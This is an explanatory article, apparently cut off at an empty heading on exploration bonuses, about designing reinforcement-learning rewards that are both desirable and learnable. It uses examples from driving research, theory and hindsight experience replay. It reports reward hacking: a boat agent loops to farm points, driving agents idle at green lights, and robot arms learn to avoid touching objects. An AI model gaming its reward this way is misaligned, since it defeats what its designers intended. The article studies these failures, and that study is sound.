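# Designing reward functions that are both desirable and learnable in deep reinforcement learning

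## Reward functions and the two demands on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, a number it receives after each action. A human designer writes the reward function, the rule that computes this number. In most systems, the reward function alone defines the task. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games, robots and language models.

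A reward function has to meet two demands. The behaviour that collects the most reward must be the behaviour the designer wants, and the program must be able to learn that behaviour in the amount of practice it gets. The best-known statement of the problem comes from a blog post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, in which Irpan (2018) wrote that making a reward function is not that difficult, but that it is hard to design one that "encourages the behaviors you want while still being learnable". Parts of the post are dated, but the problem remains. In a doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) names the same two aims and adds that they often conflict.

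### How an agent learns from reward

The learner is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the next state. For a robot arm, the state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, and the action might be the voltages on the motors. States and actions can be long lists of numbers, but the reward is always a single number, as Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook.

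The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives the probability of each possible action. Learning means changing the policy in the light of experience. Many tasks break up into episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze, after which the environment resets and the agent starts again. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, and usually later rewards count for less in it:

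G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it lies 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it lies 17 steps ahead, so a quicker route to the same reward has a slightly higher return. At this γ, a success 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. The discount factor is a design decision, like the reward, because it affects which behaviour has the highest return.

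Almost all algorithms also estimate a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state under its current policy. An arm just short of its target may have collected no reward yet, but its state has a high value if the policy usually completes the reach from there. The value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A success therefore raises the estimated value of the state just before it, then of the state before that, and so on back towards the start. If the agent never succeeds and every other reward is zero, estimates that start at zero stay at zero.

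An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never find out whether another action was better. A common rule is to take a random action with some small probability, say one time in ten, and the best-looking action otherwise. Too much exploration wastes experience on useless behaviour, while too little fixes the policy on the first thing that worked. Roy notes that no single balance suits every environment, so practitioners tune it for each application.

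In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with one entry for each state, but a camera image has far too many possible values for that. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers, which computes actions or values from the raw state and generalizes to states it was not trained on. The designer loses some guarantees by doing this. Murphy notes that Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, may diverge when a network or other approximation replaces the table. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, provably converge for many kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, which is a policy that small changes cannot improve although a better one exists. Deep reinforcement learning also needs a lot of experience. When Irpan wrote, standard tasks with simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million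 steps to learn, and the best method he cited for Atari video games needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to match human scores on the median game.

### Sparse and dense rewards

For example, a two-segment arm might have to bring its tip to a given point. One possible reward is 1 when the tip touches the point and 0 otherwise. Another is the negative of the distance from the tip to the point, which rises as the tip gets closer.

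Suppose the tip starts 40 centimetres away and a random twitch brings it to 35. The contact reward for this twitch is 0, and it would have been 0 for a twitch in the opposite direction as well. The distance reward is −0.35 for the good twitch and −0.45 for the bad one, so a single step already carries information about which way to go. The contact reward is sparse, meaning that it is the same almost everywhere and changes only on success or failure. The distance reward is dense: it varies from step to step and so gives frequent feedback. (A sparse reward need not be zero most of the time. A reward of −1 for every step until a robot escapes from a maze is sparse in this sense too.)

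Irpan describes a standard benchmark, Reacher, that uses the second kind of reward, combining the distance with a small penalty for control effort. He notes that this reward is convenient in simulation because the simulator has the exact position of everything, whereas a physical robot would need enough good sensors to measure the distance.

### What "desirable" and "learnable" mean

A reward is desirable if the behaviour with the highest expected return under it is the behaviour the designer wants. Desirability depends on the reward and the task, not on the learning algorithm, so a reward can be desirable even if no existing method could learn from it.

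A reward is learnable if a given algorithm, from a given starting policy and with a given budget of experience, reaches behaviour with a high return under that reward. Learnability therefore depends on the reward and the training set-up, not on what the designer wants. A claim that a reward is learnable is incomplete unless it specifies the algorithm, starting policy and budget. The contact reward may be unlearnable for an arm that starts with random movements and has an hour of practice, but learnable for the same arm if its starting policy already gets within a centimetre of the point.

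A reward can be learnable without being desirable, as an exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows. A robot in a maze receives a reward of +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting. After a while, the designer finds that the robot is getting no better at escaping. This is because an escape after 20 steps and an escape after 20,000 both have a return of 1, so a robot that wanders at random until it finds the exit already gets the highest possible return. The reward is learnable, trivially so if random wandering eventually leads to the exit, but it is not desirable for a designer who wants a quick escape. A reward of −1 per step fixes this, because the two escapes then have returns of −20 and −20,000. A discount factor below 1 would also fix it.

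Recent papers on automatic reward design combine both properties into one. *MLREF* (2026) defines a reward design problem as an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a fitness function that scores a trained policy on the task. This score is a task metric, the measure the designer uses to judge the result, and it may differ from the reward. The solution is the candidate whose trained policy has the highest fitness, R* = arg max F(π_R), where π_R is the policy that the algorithm produces from the reward R. *RDA* (2026) uses the same form but replaces the fitness function with a score for how well the behaviour matches an instruction given, for instance, as text or video.

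This is what a designer ultimately cares about, but it means that a reward whose best-scoring behaviour is unwanted can still rank highest, provided that the algorithm never reaches that behaviour. The same reward may fail with a better algorithm or a longer run. *MLREF* also states that the choice of reward entirely determines the behaviour learned. That is true of a perfect maximiser, but the paper's own formula includes the algorithm.

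### Why writing a reward looks easy

For many tasks, one line of code can test for success. An arm has reached its target point if the distance from its tip to that point is below some threshold, and a chess program can detect checkmate. Roy explains that this is attractive because the designer only has to be able to rate solutions, not know how to produce them. This reduces the need for expert knowledge and removes the ceiling that human examples would impose, which is how a program could surpass the best human Go player in 2016.

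Sutton and Barto advise using the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They argue that a chess-playing agent should be rewarded for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might find a way to reach the subgoals without winning. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and each captured piece +0.2, with no discounting. A game lost after fourteen captures then has a return of 1.8, while a game won after three captures has a return of 1.6. Even an agent that is certain to win gets a higher return by delaying checkmate to take more pieces. Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about how to play in the initial policy or the initial value function instead.

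The distinction between what an agent should achieve and how it should achieve it is less clear than the advice suggests. In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that picks up objects and puts them down, with a reward of +1 for each object and a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty is part of the goal if the owner wants smooth movement for its own sake, but the same code is a hint about method if smoothness is only supposed to help the robot place more objects.

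The problem is also easy to overlook because Atari games come with a score, so researchers who train on them all use the same reward and never have to write one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks generally supply the reward, while real applications rarely come with a well-defined one, and that it is hard to check whether a reward captures its designer's intent.

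### The argument that it is hard

The case for Irpan's claim can take the form of five premises and a conclusion.

1. Only a desirable reward makes the wanted behaviour the best-scoring one.
2. The desirable rewards that are easiest to write pay only on success.
3. An agent that starts from random behaviour rarely succeeds, so it gets no signal from such a reward.
4. Hints that supply a signal easily change which behaviour scores best.
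5. Whether an agent can learn from a reward comes out only in training.

Therefore a designer who wants a reward that meets both demands has to find it by experiment.

The first premise is true by definition, but how much it matters in practice depends on how thoroughly the algorithm searches. A weak learner may never discover the unwanted behaviour that a faulty reward favours. Irpan argues that the reward must capture exactly what the designer wants, because reinforcement learning tends to overfit to its reward. Roy adds that the difficulty appears to grow as algorithms become more capable.

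The second premise has exceptions. In some tasks, the designer cares about a quantity that changes from moment to moment. Sutton and Barto give the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, where the reward can be the current rate of production. That reward is dense and, if output is all that matters, also desirable, so the two demands do not conflict. The argument applies to tasks with a definite end state, such as a stacked block or a won game, where partial progress has no value of its own.

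"Rarely" in the third premise is a matter of degree, and Irpan grants that a sparse reward sometimes works, though often it does not. "Random" is a condition that the designer can sometimes change. The premise does not apply to an agent that starts with a competent policy, and Sutton and Barto's advice about the initial policy suggests this approach.

A mathematical result counts against the fourth premise. Adding rewards for progress or good form is called reward shaping, and Murphy reports a proof that one class of such additions, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. The premise still holds because it includes the word "easily", but it does not cover every hint.

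The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise. The first four establish only that the two demands pull against each other; if designers could calculate in advance how fast an agent would learn from a given reward, they could look for a compromise on paper. Some theory of this kind exists for environments with finitely many states and actions. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) defines the maximum expected hitting cost, which measures how costly it is to get from one state to another. Potential-based shaping changes this number, and with it the speed of learning, by at most a factor of two. This result predicts learnability from the reward alone, but only in small problems whose states and actions can all be listed. It does not carry over to a neural network that learns from camera images, because the network's own errors also affect the outcome.

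Practice is consistent with the conclusion. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reports that even expert practitioners commonly arrive at their rewards by trial and error and still run into reward hacking (high reward for behaviour the designer did not want) and behaviour that people would not have preferred. This does not prove that trial and error is necessary, and the paper proposes a more orderly procedure. The designer derives measurable outcomes from the basic objectives, keeps a small set of them as reward terms, and then sets their weights by asking people which outcomes they prefer.

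## Desirable rewards: does the wanted behaviour score highest?

A designer can check whether a reward is desirable without training an agent. The designer takes a few kinds of behaviour that people can already rank, works out the return of each, and checks whether ranking them by return gives the same order. Researchers have checked some published rewards for self-driving cars this way, and most failed.

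### The boat race

The standard example of an undesirable reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

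OpenAI adds that a boat could not have scored as much by completing the course in the normal way. The learning algorithm had therefore worked, and the reward was at fault. Irpan suggests an alternative that gives +1 for finishing under a given time and 0 otherwise. That reward is desirable, takes one line to write and is nonzero only on success, as premise 2 predicts.

Researchers call behaviour like the lagoon loop reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that these terms unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed function. To locate the fault, they suggest comparing the estimated return of the agent's behaviour with that of the same behaviour with only the unwanted part removed. If the original behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole.

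In theory, almost any stand-in for the real goal has a loophole. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or, trivially, if both rank all policies in the same order. For deterministic policies, or a finite set of random ones, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem does not show how much damage a loophole does or whether an agent will find it.

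### Wrong measures, missing terms and wrong weights

The boat race reward measured hits on targets rather than finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a hint that changed the best policy, whereas OpenAI says the score came with the game and its researchers adopted it. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault in a popular driving reward that gives the car points at every step for matching a target speed. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

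A reward can also measure each of its terms correctly but leave out something that matters. If it rewards progress but has no term for the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Omitting a term is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine driving papers whose rewards have no term for comfort. But adding the missing terms can create overlaps. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both penalise damage to the car.

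Finally, a reward can include all the right terms but weight them wrongly. One reward in Knox and colleagues' study subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, to encourage the car to arrive quickly, and 10 for a collision. A car stuck behind an obstacle that never moves therefore loses as much by waiting ten seconds as by driving into the obstacle. The reward should penalise both delay and collisions, but a collision is much worse than a ten-second delay.

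### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and asked their authors for details that the papers left out. Their eight checks and the results follow.

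| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about method, with no argument that they are harmless | 13 of 19 rewards include shaping |
| Preference order | People and the reward rank two drives differently | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would not accept | None of 9 requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
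| Learnable loopholes | The reward pays for a trained agent's bad habits | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms cover the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

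A failure on any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. Failures on the other four are only warnings.

The shaping terms encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues concede that what counts as shaping is partly subjective. For instance, they did not count one paper among the 13 because its reward for keeping to the right matches the law in some US states. A more serious problem is that none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated the shaping terms from the true reward, and most judged their policies by some measure other than return. If such a car often crashed, a reader therefore cannot easily tell whether the reward or the learning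 was at fault.

### Crashing or staying parked

The preference test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for a crash. Its return is +3, while a parked car's is 0.

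A published reward with the same fault appeared in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 0.00002 for collision damage and up to 2 for leaving the lane. On a route of one kilometre, Knox and colleagues calculate these returns:

- successful drive: 1000 + 3 = 1003
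- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- staying parked: 0

Wrecking the car costs less than the reward for a tenth of a millimetre of progress.

Nine of the ten closely studied rewards allow this calculation, and seven of them score the crash higher than the parked car. Excluding one that comes from a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply, leaves six of eight. The calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it. Discounting would not correct the CARLA reward, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash after 30 seconds carries only about 5% of its nominal penalty, measured from the start of the drive.

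In all nine rewards, a successful drive has a higher return than a crash or staying parked, so the wanted behaviour scores highest of the three. That would be enough to defend the rewards if a drive without a crash were always possible, but every real policy has some chance of crashing. Suppose that, in thick fog, one trip in three ends in a crash halfway. Under the CARLA reward, setting off has an expected return of 2/3 × 1003 + 1/3 × 501 ≈ 836, against 0 for staying parked, so the best available choice under this reward is to drive into the fog.

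The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) is still a weighted sum of terms for progress, speed, distance from the lane centre and crashes, so whether it passes the preference test depends on the weights. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a 3.2-second stretch scores −5 if it contains a collision or takes the car more than half a metre off the drivable area, however much progress the car makes. A safely parked car scores 0 over the same time, so this reward passes the test.

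### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can pass the preference test and still favour reckless driving. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, the proportion p of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the return. Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

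If the car succeeds more often than this, the reward favours driving over staying parked.

For example, suppose a successful 10 km trip has a return of 100, staying parked 0, and a crash halfway −20. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return at p = 20/120 = 1/6, or one successful trip for every five crashes. At that rate the car covers 7 km per crash: 2 km on successful trips and 5 km on the trip that ends in the crash. Driving therefore has the higher expected return for any car that averages more than 7 km per crash. To raise this threshold to 100,000 km without changing the other two returns, the designer would have to set the return of a crash at about −1,000,000.

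Knox's slides warn that such large numbers also cause problems if the training software clips rewards, meaning it limits each one to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a collision becomes −1, the same size as a reward of +1 for reaching the destination.

Only two of the nine rewards scored a parked car above a crash, and neither came close to an acceptable risk. One, for crossing junctions, gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. For a left turn of about 20 metres, Knox and colleagues put the returns at 0.8 for success, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. Attempting the turn therefore scores better than waiting whenever the chance of success is above p = 0.83, which allows one crash every 110 metres. The other, stricter reward allowed a crash about every kilometre. That is 2,000 times the rate they estimated for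 drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the age group's record of police-reported crashes.

The comparison with human drivers is rough, because both rewards were for very short routes through junctions or bends, where crashes are presumably more frequent per kilometre than on an average road. But these routes would have to be enormously more dangerous to account for a factor of 2,000.

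### The case for a light crash penalty

Some designers might choose a light crash penalty on purpose. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if the penalty is a million, it correctly learns that not driving is better than driving with its current policy. It then stops moving, so it gets no more practice and never improves. *DriveMind* (2025) gives some support for this worry. Agents trained on penalties alone converged to a speed near zero, and another reward with large safety penalties often produced overcautious driving. The near-zero speeds are weaker evidence because those agents got no reward for progress, so standing still would have been the best policy even with small penalties.

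Knox and colleagues reply that no fixed light penalty solves the problem. The penalty needed to discourage crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives, so it changes during training. But the true reward describes the task and should not change with the agent's skill. They suggest setting the true penalty to reflect a level of risk that people would accept, starting training with a much smaller penalty, and gradually raising it to the true value, much as some robotics teams now do with their penalties. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives well. The paper tests neither proposal.

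Jaeger and colleagues reward the agent at each step for the percentage of the route it completed, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. They keep this penalty small throughout so that an agent early in training does not get a lower return for driving than for staying still. An agent that crashes halfway along the route therefore gets a return of about 50 − 1 = 49, so by this arithmetic the reward fails the preference test.

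Even so, the policy trained with this reward beat a popular earlier planner by 42 points, scoring 64 on a CARLA benchmark that multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. However, it also had 30 times as much training data as earlier work. A drive that completes the route without any infraction earns both the highest return under this reward and the best possible benchmark score. That may be enough in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. The same reward would be a poor guide to whether the car is safe enough for a real road, because it ranks a drive that is certain to crash halfway along the route above not setting off.

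### Measuring partial agreement

The preference test gives a yes or no for each pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the full record of one run, and the score measures how far the returns of a set of trajectories agree with a person's ranking of them:

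σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their driving example, success has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The score counts every pair equally, which is a weakness here because the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10% risk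 of a crash.

The 2025 study tested whether the score helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners worked with a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. Booth and colleagues had already found that experts struggle to write rewards for this task. In each round, the participants saw two reward functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories, and picked the reward that fitted the ranking better. Every participant did this with the reward functions alone, with the score added, and with both the score and a chart.

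| | Rewards only | With score | With score and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that led to better policies | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reported mental workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

Given only the reward functions, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. The differences in time were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the times exclude the work of producing the ranking. The design also favoured the score, because the ranking came from the task metric, with no human expert involved, and the same metric was then used to judge which reward had led to the better policy.

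*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which used preferences from a person who had watched video clips. Eleven practitioners, some of whom may have been in the previous test, adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not (p = 0.042). The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the groups had only six and five members and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The score also saved little labour, as participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without.

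### Why driving has no simple success test

Premise 2 claims that the desirable rewards that are easiest to write are given only on success. This works for a boat race because everyone agrees on what finishing means. For driving, more than twenty of the papers covered in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) use a sparse reward for reaching the goal. But a reward for arriving without a collision is not desirable, even though it is easy to write and given only on success, because a smooth, lawful drive earns the same return as one that frightens the passengers and runs every red light.

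Knox and colleagues tried to write some of the missing terms and had difficulty with each. The obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before pickup, though most passengers would prefer the second. Breaking the law can lead to fines, time in court or prison, which have no obvious common unit. A driver who brakes late but safely can still frighten passengers, and surveying them after every ride to measure this would be intrusive and rely on biased answers.

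One possible solution is to price every outcome. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would cost $11.60 in the reward. This removes the need to choose arbitrary weights, but only for outcomes that have a price. Designers must also decide what each term should measure, and Abouelazm and colleagues found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort to put into a reward. The simplest safety term in use gives the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

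Driving is therefore another exception to premise 2. The designer needs many terms just to state the task, and can get any of their weights wrong before training starts.

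## Learnable rewards: can the agent find the behaviour that scores?

Premise 3 is that an agent starting from random behaviour rarely succeeds, so it gets no signal from a reward given only on success. Researchers have found several ways to make success more likely without changing the success test.

### Why equal returns give no signal

Policy gradient methods show the problem most directly. They change the policy in the direction that should raise the expected return, which in a simple version is

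∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s) × (G − b) ]

J is the expected return, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. ∇log π(a|s) is the change to the network that makes this action more likely. G is the return of the episode, and b is the average return over recent episodes. The sum runs over the steps of the episode. The update makes an episode's actions more likely if its return is above average and less likely if it is below.

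Suppose an agent plays ten episodes and succeeds in one, for a reward of 1. Subtracting the average return of 0.1 gives the actions in the successful episode a weight of 0.9 and all the others a weight of −0.1. If the agent fails all ten times, every return and every weight is 0, so the policy doesn't change. The same happens if each failure returns −50, because the average is also −50. The policy changes only when returns differ between episodes. Devidze (2024) points out in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent without this variation keeps acting at random until it happens to collect a different reward, which can take an extremely long time.

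The more ways there are to fail, the longer an agent can take to find the behaviour that scores. If it chooses between four actions at each of 20 steps and only one sequence succeeds, random behaviour finds that sequence about once in 4²⁰ ≈ 10¹² episodes. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that for any algorithm, there is some task of a given length in which the algorithm must try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one.

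### Delay and credit assignment

Even when the agent succeeds, it has to work out which of its actions were responsible, a problem called credit assignment. In the example above, every action in the successful episode gets the weight 0.9, including any that did nothing or made success less likely. Useless actions also turn up in failed episodes, so their weights roughly cancel over many episodes. The more actions between a decision and its reward, the more episodes this takes.

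Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure the delay by the reward horizon. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if looking H steps ahead is enough to find the best next action in every state that the best policy visits. The difference in return between the best plan and its rivals must also be clear enough to detect despite random variation. The horizon can range from 1, where the next reward is enough to identify the best action, to the length of the task, where all the information comes at the end.

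Laud and DeJong's algorithm tries every plan of length H in each state it needs to learn. The amount of practice it needs grows exponentially with H but does not depend on the total number of states. With four actions and no randomness, there are 64 plans of three steps and about a billion plans of 15 steps.

They also tested an ordinary Q-learning algorithm on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They started with a shaping reward that already worked well and gave it less and less often, each time as an average over the actions since the last reward.

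| When the walker received the shaping reward | Episodes until it averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Delay clearly slowed learning, but a delay 15 times as long made learning only about three times slower. The theory's exponential growth applies to the constructed algorithm, which has to try every plan.

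### When random behaviour is enough

A long delay alone does not make a reward unlearnable. Laidlaw and colleagues compare three kinds of reward. The following table shows each kind in a ten-step task where every step offers one right action and one wrong one. After its first action, the agent acts at random.

| Reward | Average return after a right first action | After a wrong first action |
|---|---|---|
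| 1 for each right action until the first mistake | just under 2 | 0 |
| The same points, all paid at the end | just under 2 | 0 |
| 1 only if all ten actions are right | 1/512 | 0 |

The delayed points have the longest possible reward horizon, yet a few random episodes are enough to show which first action is better. With the last reward, the agent needs hundreds of episodes to see any difference. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this difficulty by the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively if it judges each plan by acting at random afterwards. For the first two rewards in the table, the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the task, while for the last it is about as long as the task.

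They tested the idea on 155 benchmark environments, mostly short versions of Atari and other video games, with all randomness removed. In 104 of them, the action with the highest average return when followed by random behaviour was always the best action. PPO, a popular policy gradient method, found the best policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. In one environment, the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case theoretical bound was more than 10²⁵ steps of practice, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

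Premise 3 is therefore too broad if it means that random behaviour never provides a signal. It does so whenever good actions return noticeably more, on average, than bad ones when each is followed by random behaviour. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed, which counts against premise 5, the claim that learnability can be determined only by training. However, calculating the effective horizon requires a complete list of the states, and the study did not cover environments with randomness or continuous actions such as motor voltages.

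### Turning failures into successes for another goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) describes an easy task with an unlearnable reward. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one bit. The agent starts with a random row and a random target, and receives −1 per step until its row matches the target. Anyone who understands the task can solve it by flipping each wrong bit once.

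With 40 bits there are 2⁴⁰ ≈ 10¹² states, and only one of them ends the penalty. An episode lasts 40 steps, so the agent sees at most 41 states. If its actions don't depend on the target, it will succeed at most once in about 27 billion episodes. With 13 bits, the same calculation gives at most one success in about 600 episodes. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

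Hindsight experience replay, the method the paper introduces, makes use of the failures. It works as follows:

1. The program picks a goal for the episode and gives it to the policy as an extra input, next to the state.
2. The agent acts, and the program stores every step together with its reward for that goal.
3. The program picks a different goal that the agent did reach, such as the final state of the episode.
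4. It recalculates the rewards as if this had been the goal from the start, and stores a second copy of the episode.
5. The network trains on both copies.

For example, suppose three bits start at 000 and the target is 111. The agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, which gives 100, 110 and 010. All three steps earn −1. In the second copy the target is 010, so the last step earns 0, and the agent learns to flip the first bit to get from 110 to 010. After enough such episodes, the network generalizes to targets it has never reached. With this addition, DQN solved the task for up to 50 bits.

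The relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. It requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from another policy's actions.

### Robot arms with a pass-or-fail reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target out of the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. The reward was 0 if the object was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, failed all three tasks on its own but solved them almost perfectly with hindsight replay. The best substitute goals were a few positions that the object reached later in the same episode. Goals drawn at random from the whole of training worked worst.

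The method helped even when the target was the same in every episode, although the agent learned faster with varied targets. The pick-and-place policy also transferred to a physical arm, succeeding in two of five trials at first and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise added to the positions. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same kind of reward and replay to train an arm to push a puck. They varied the simulated physics between episodes, and the policy then worked on a real arm without further training.

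Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail reward with several dense rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. Surprisingly, DDPG then failed all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. The researchers suggest two reasons: distance-based rewards differ from the test for success, which is whether the object ends up within a certain radius of the target, and these rewards also penalise clumsy attempts. The best of them was the negative of the squared distance in metres, which gives the arm −0.04 per step if it leaves a box 20 centimetres from the target and −0.09 if it knocks the box out to 30 centimetres. An arm that cannot yet push accurately may therefore do better by leaving the box alone, and some of the trained arms did learn not to touch it.

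These were simple formulas, and the paper concedes that successful work on hard manipulation tasks usually relied on more complicated ones. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a later comparison on similar tasks, found a less extreme difference that depended on the algorithm. DDPG with hindsight replay could learn from dense rewards but did best with sparse ones, while plain DDPG usually found dense rewards easier. The paper's explanation for the better results with sparse rewards is that a network can estimate a sparse return more easily, because it only has to tell successful states from failed ones, and that a dense reward pushes the policy towards one particular strategy.

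Hindsight replay requires a task with many possible goals and a rule that maps any state to a goal that the state satisfies. When the task is to move a box on a table, that goal is the box's current position. A lost game of chess also ends in some position, but practising reaching that position does little to teach the agent to win.

The substitute goals must also lead towards the real ones. *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2021) notes that if the goals an agent reaches by chance do not overlap with the goals its designer wants, the wanted goals remain too hard. For instance, a robot arm that has never lifted a box only gets substitute goals in which the box is on the table.

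### Bonuses for exploring

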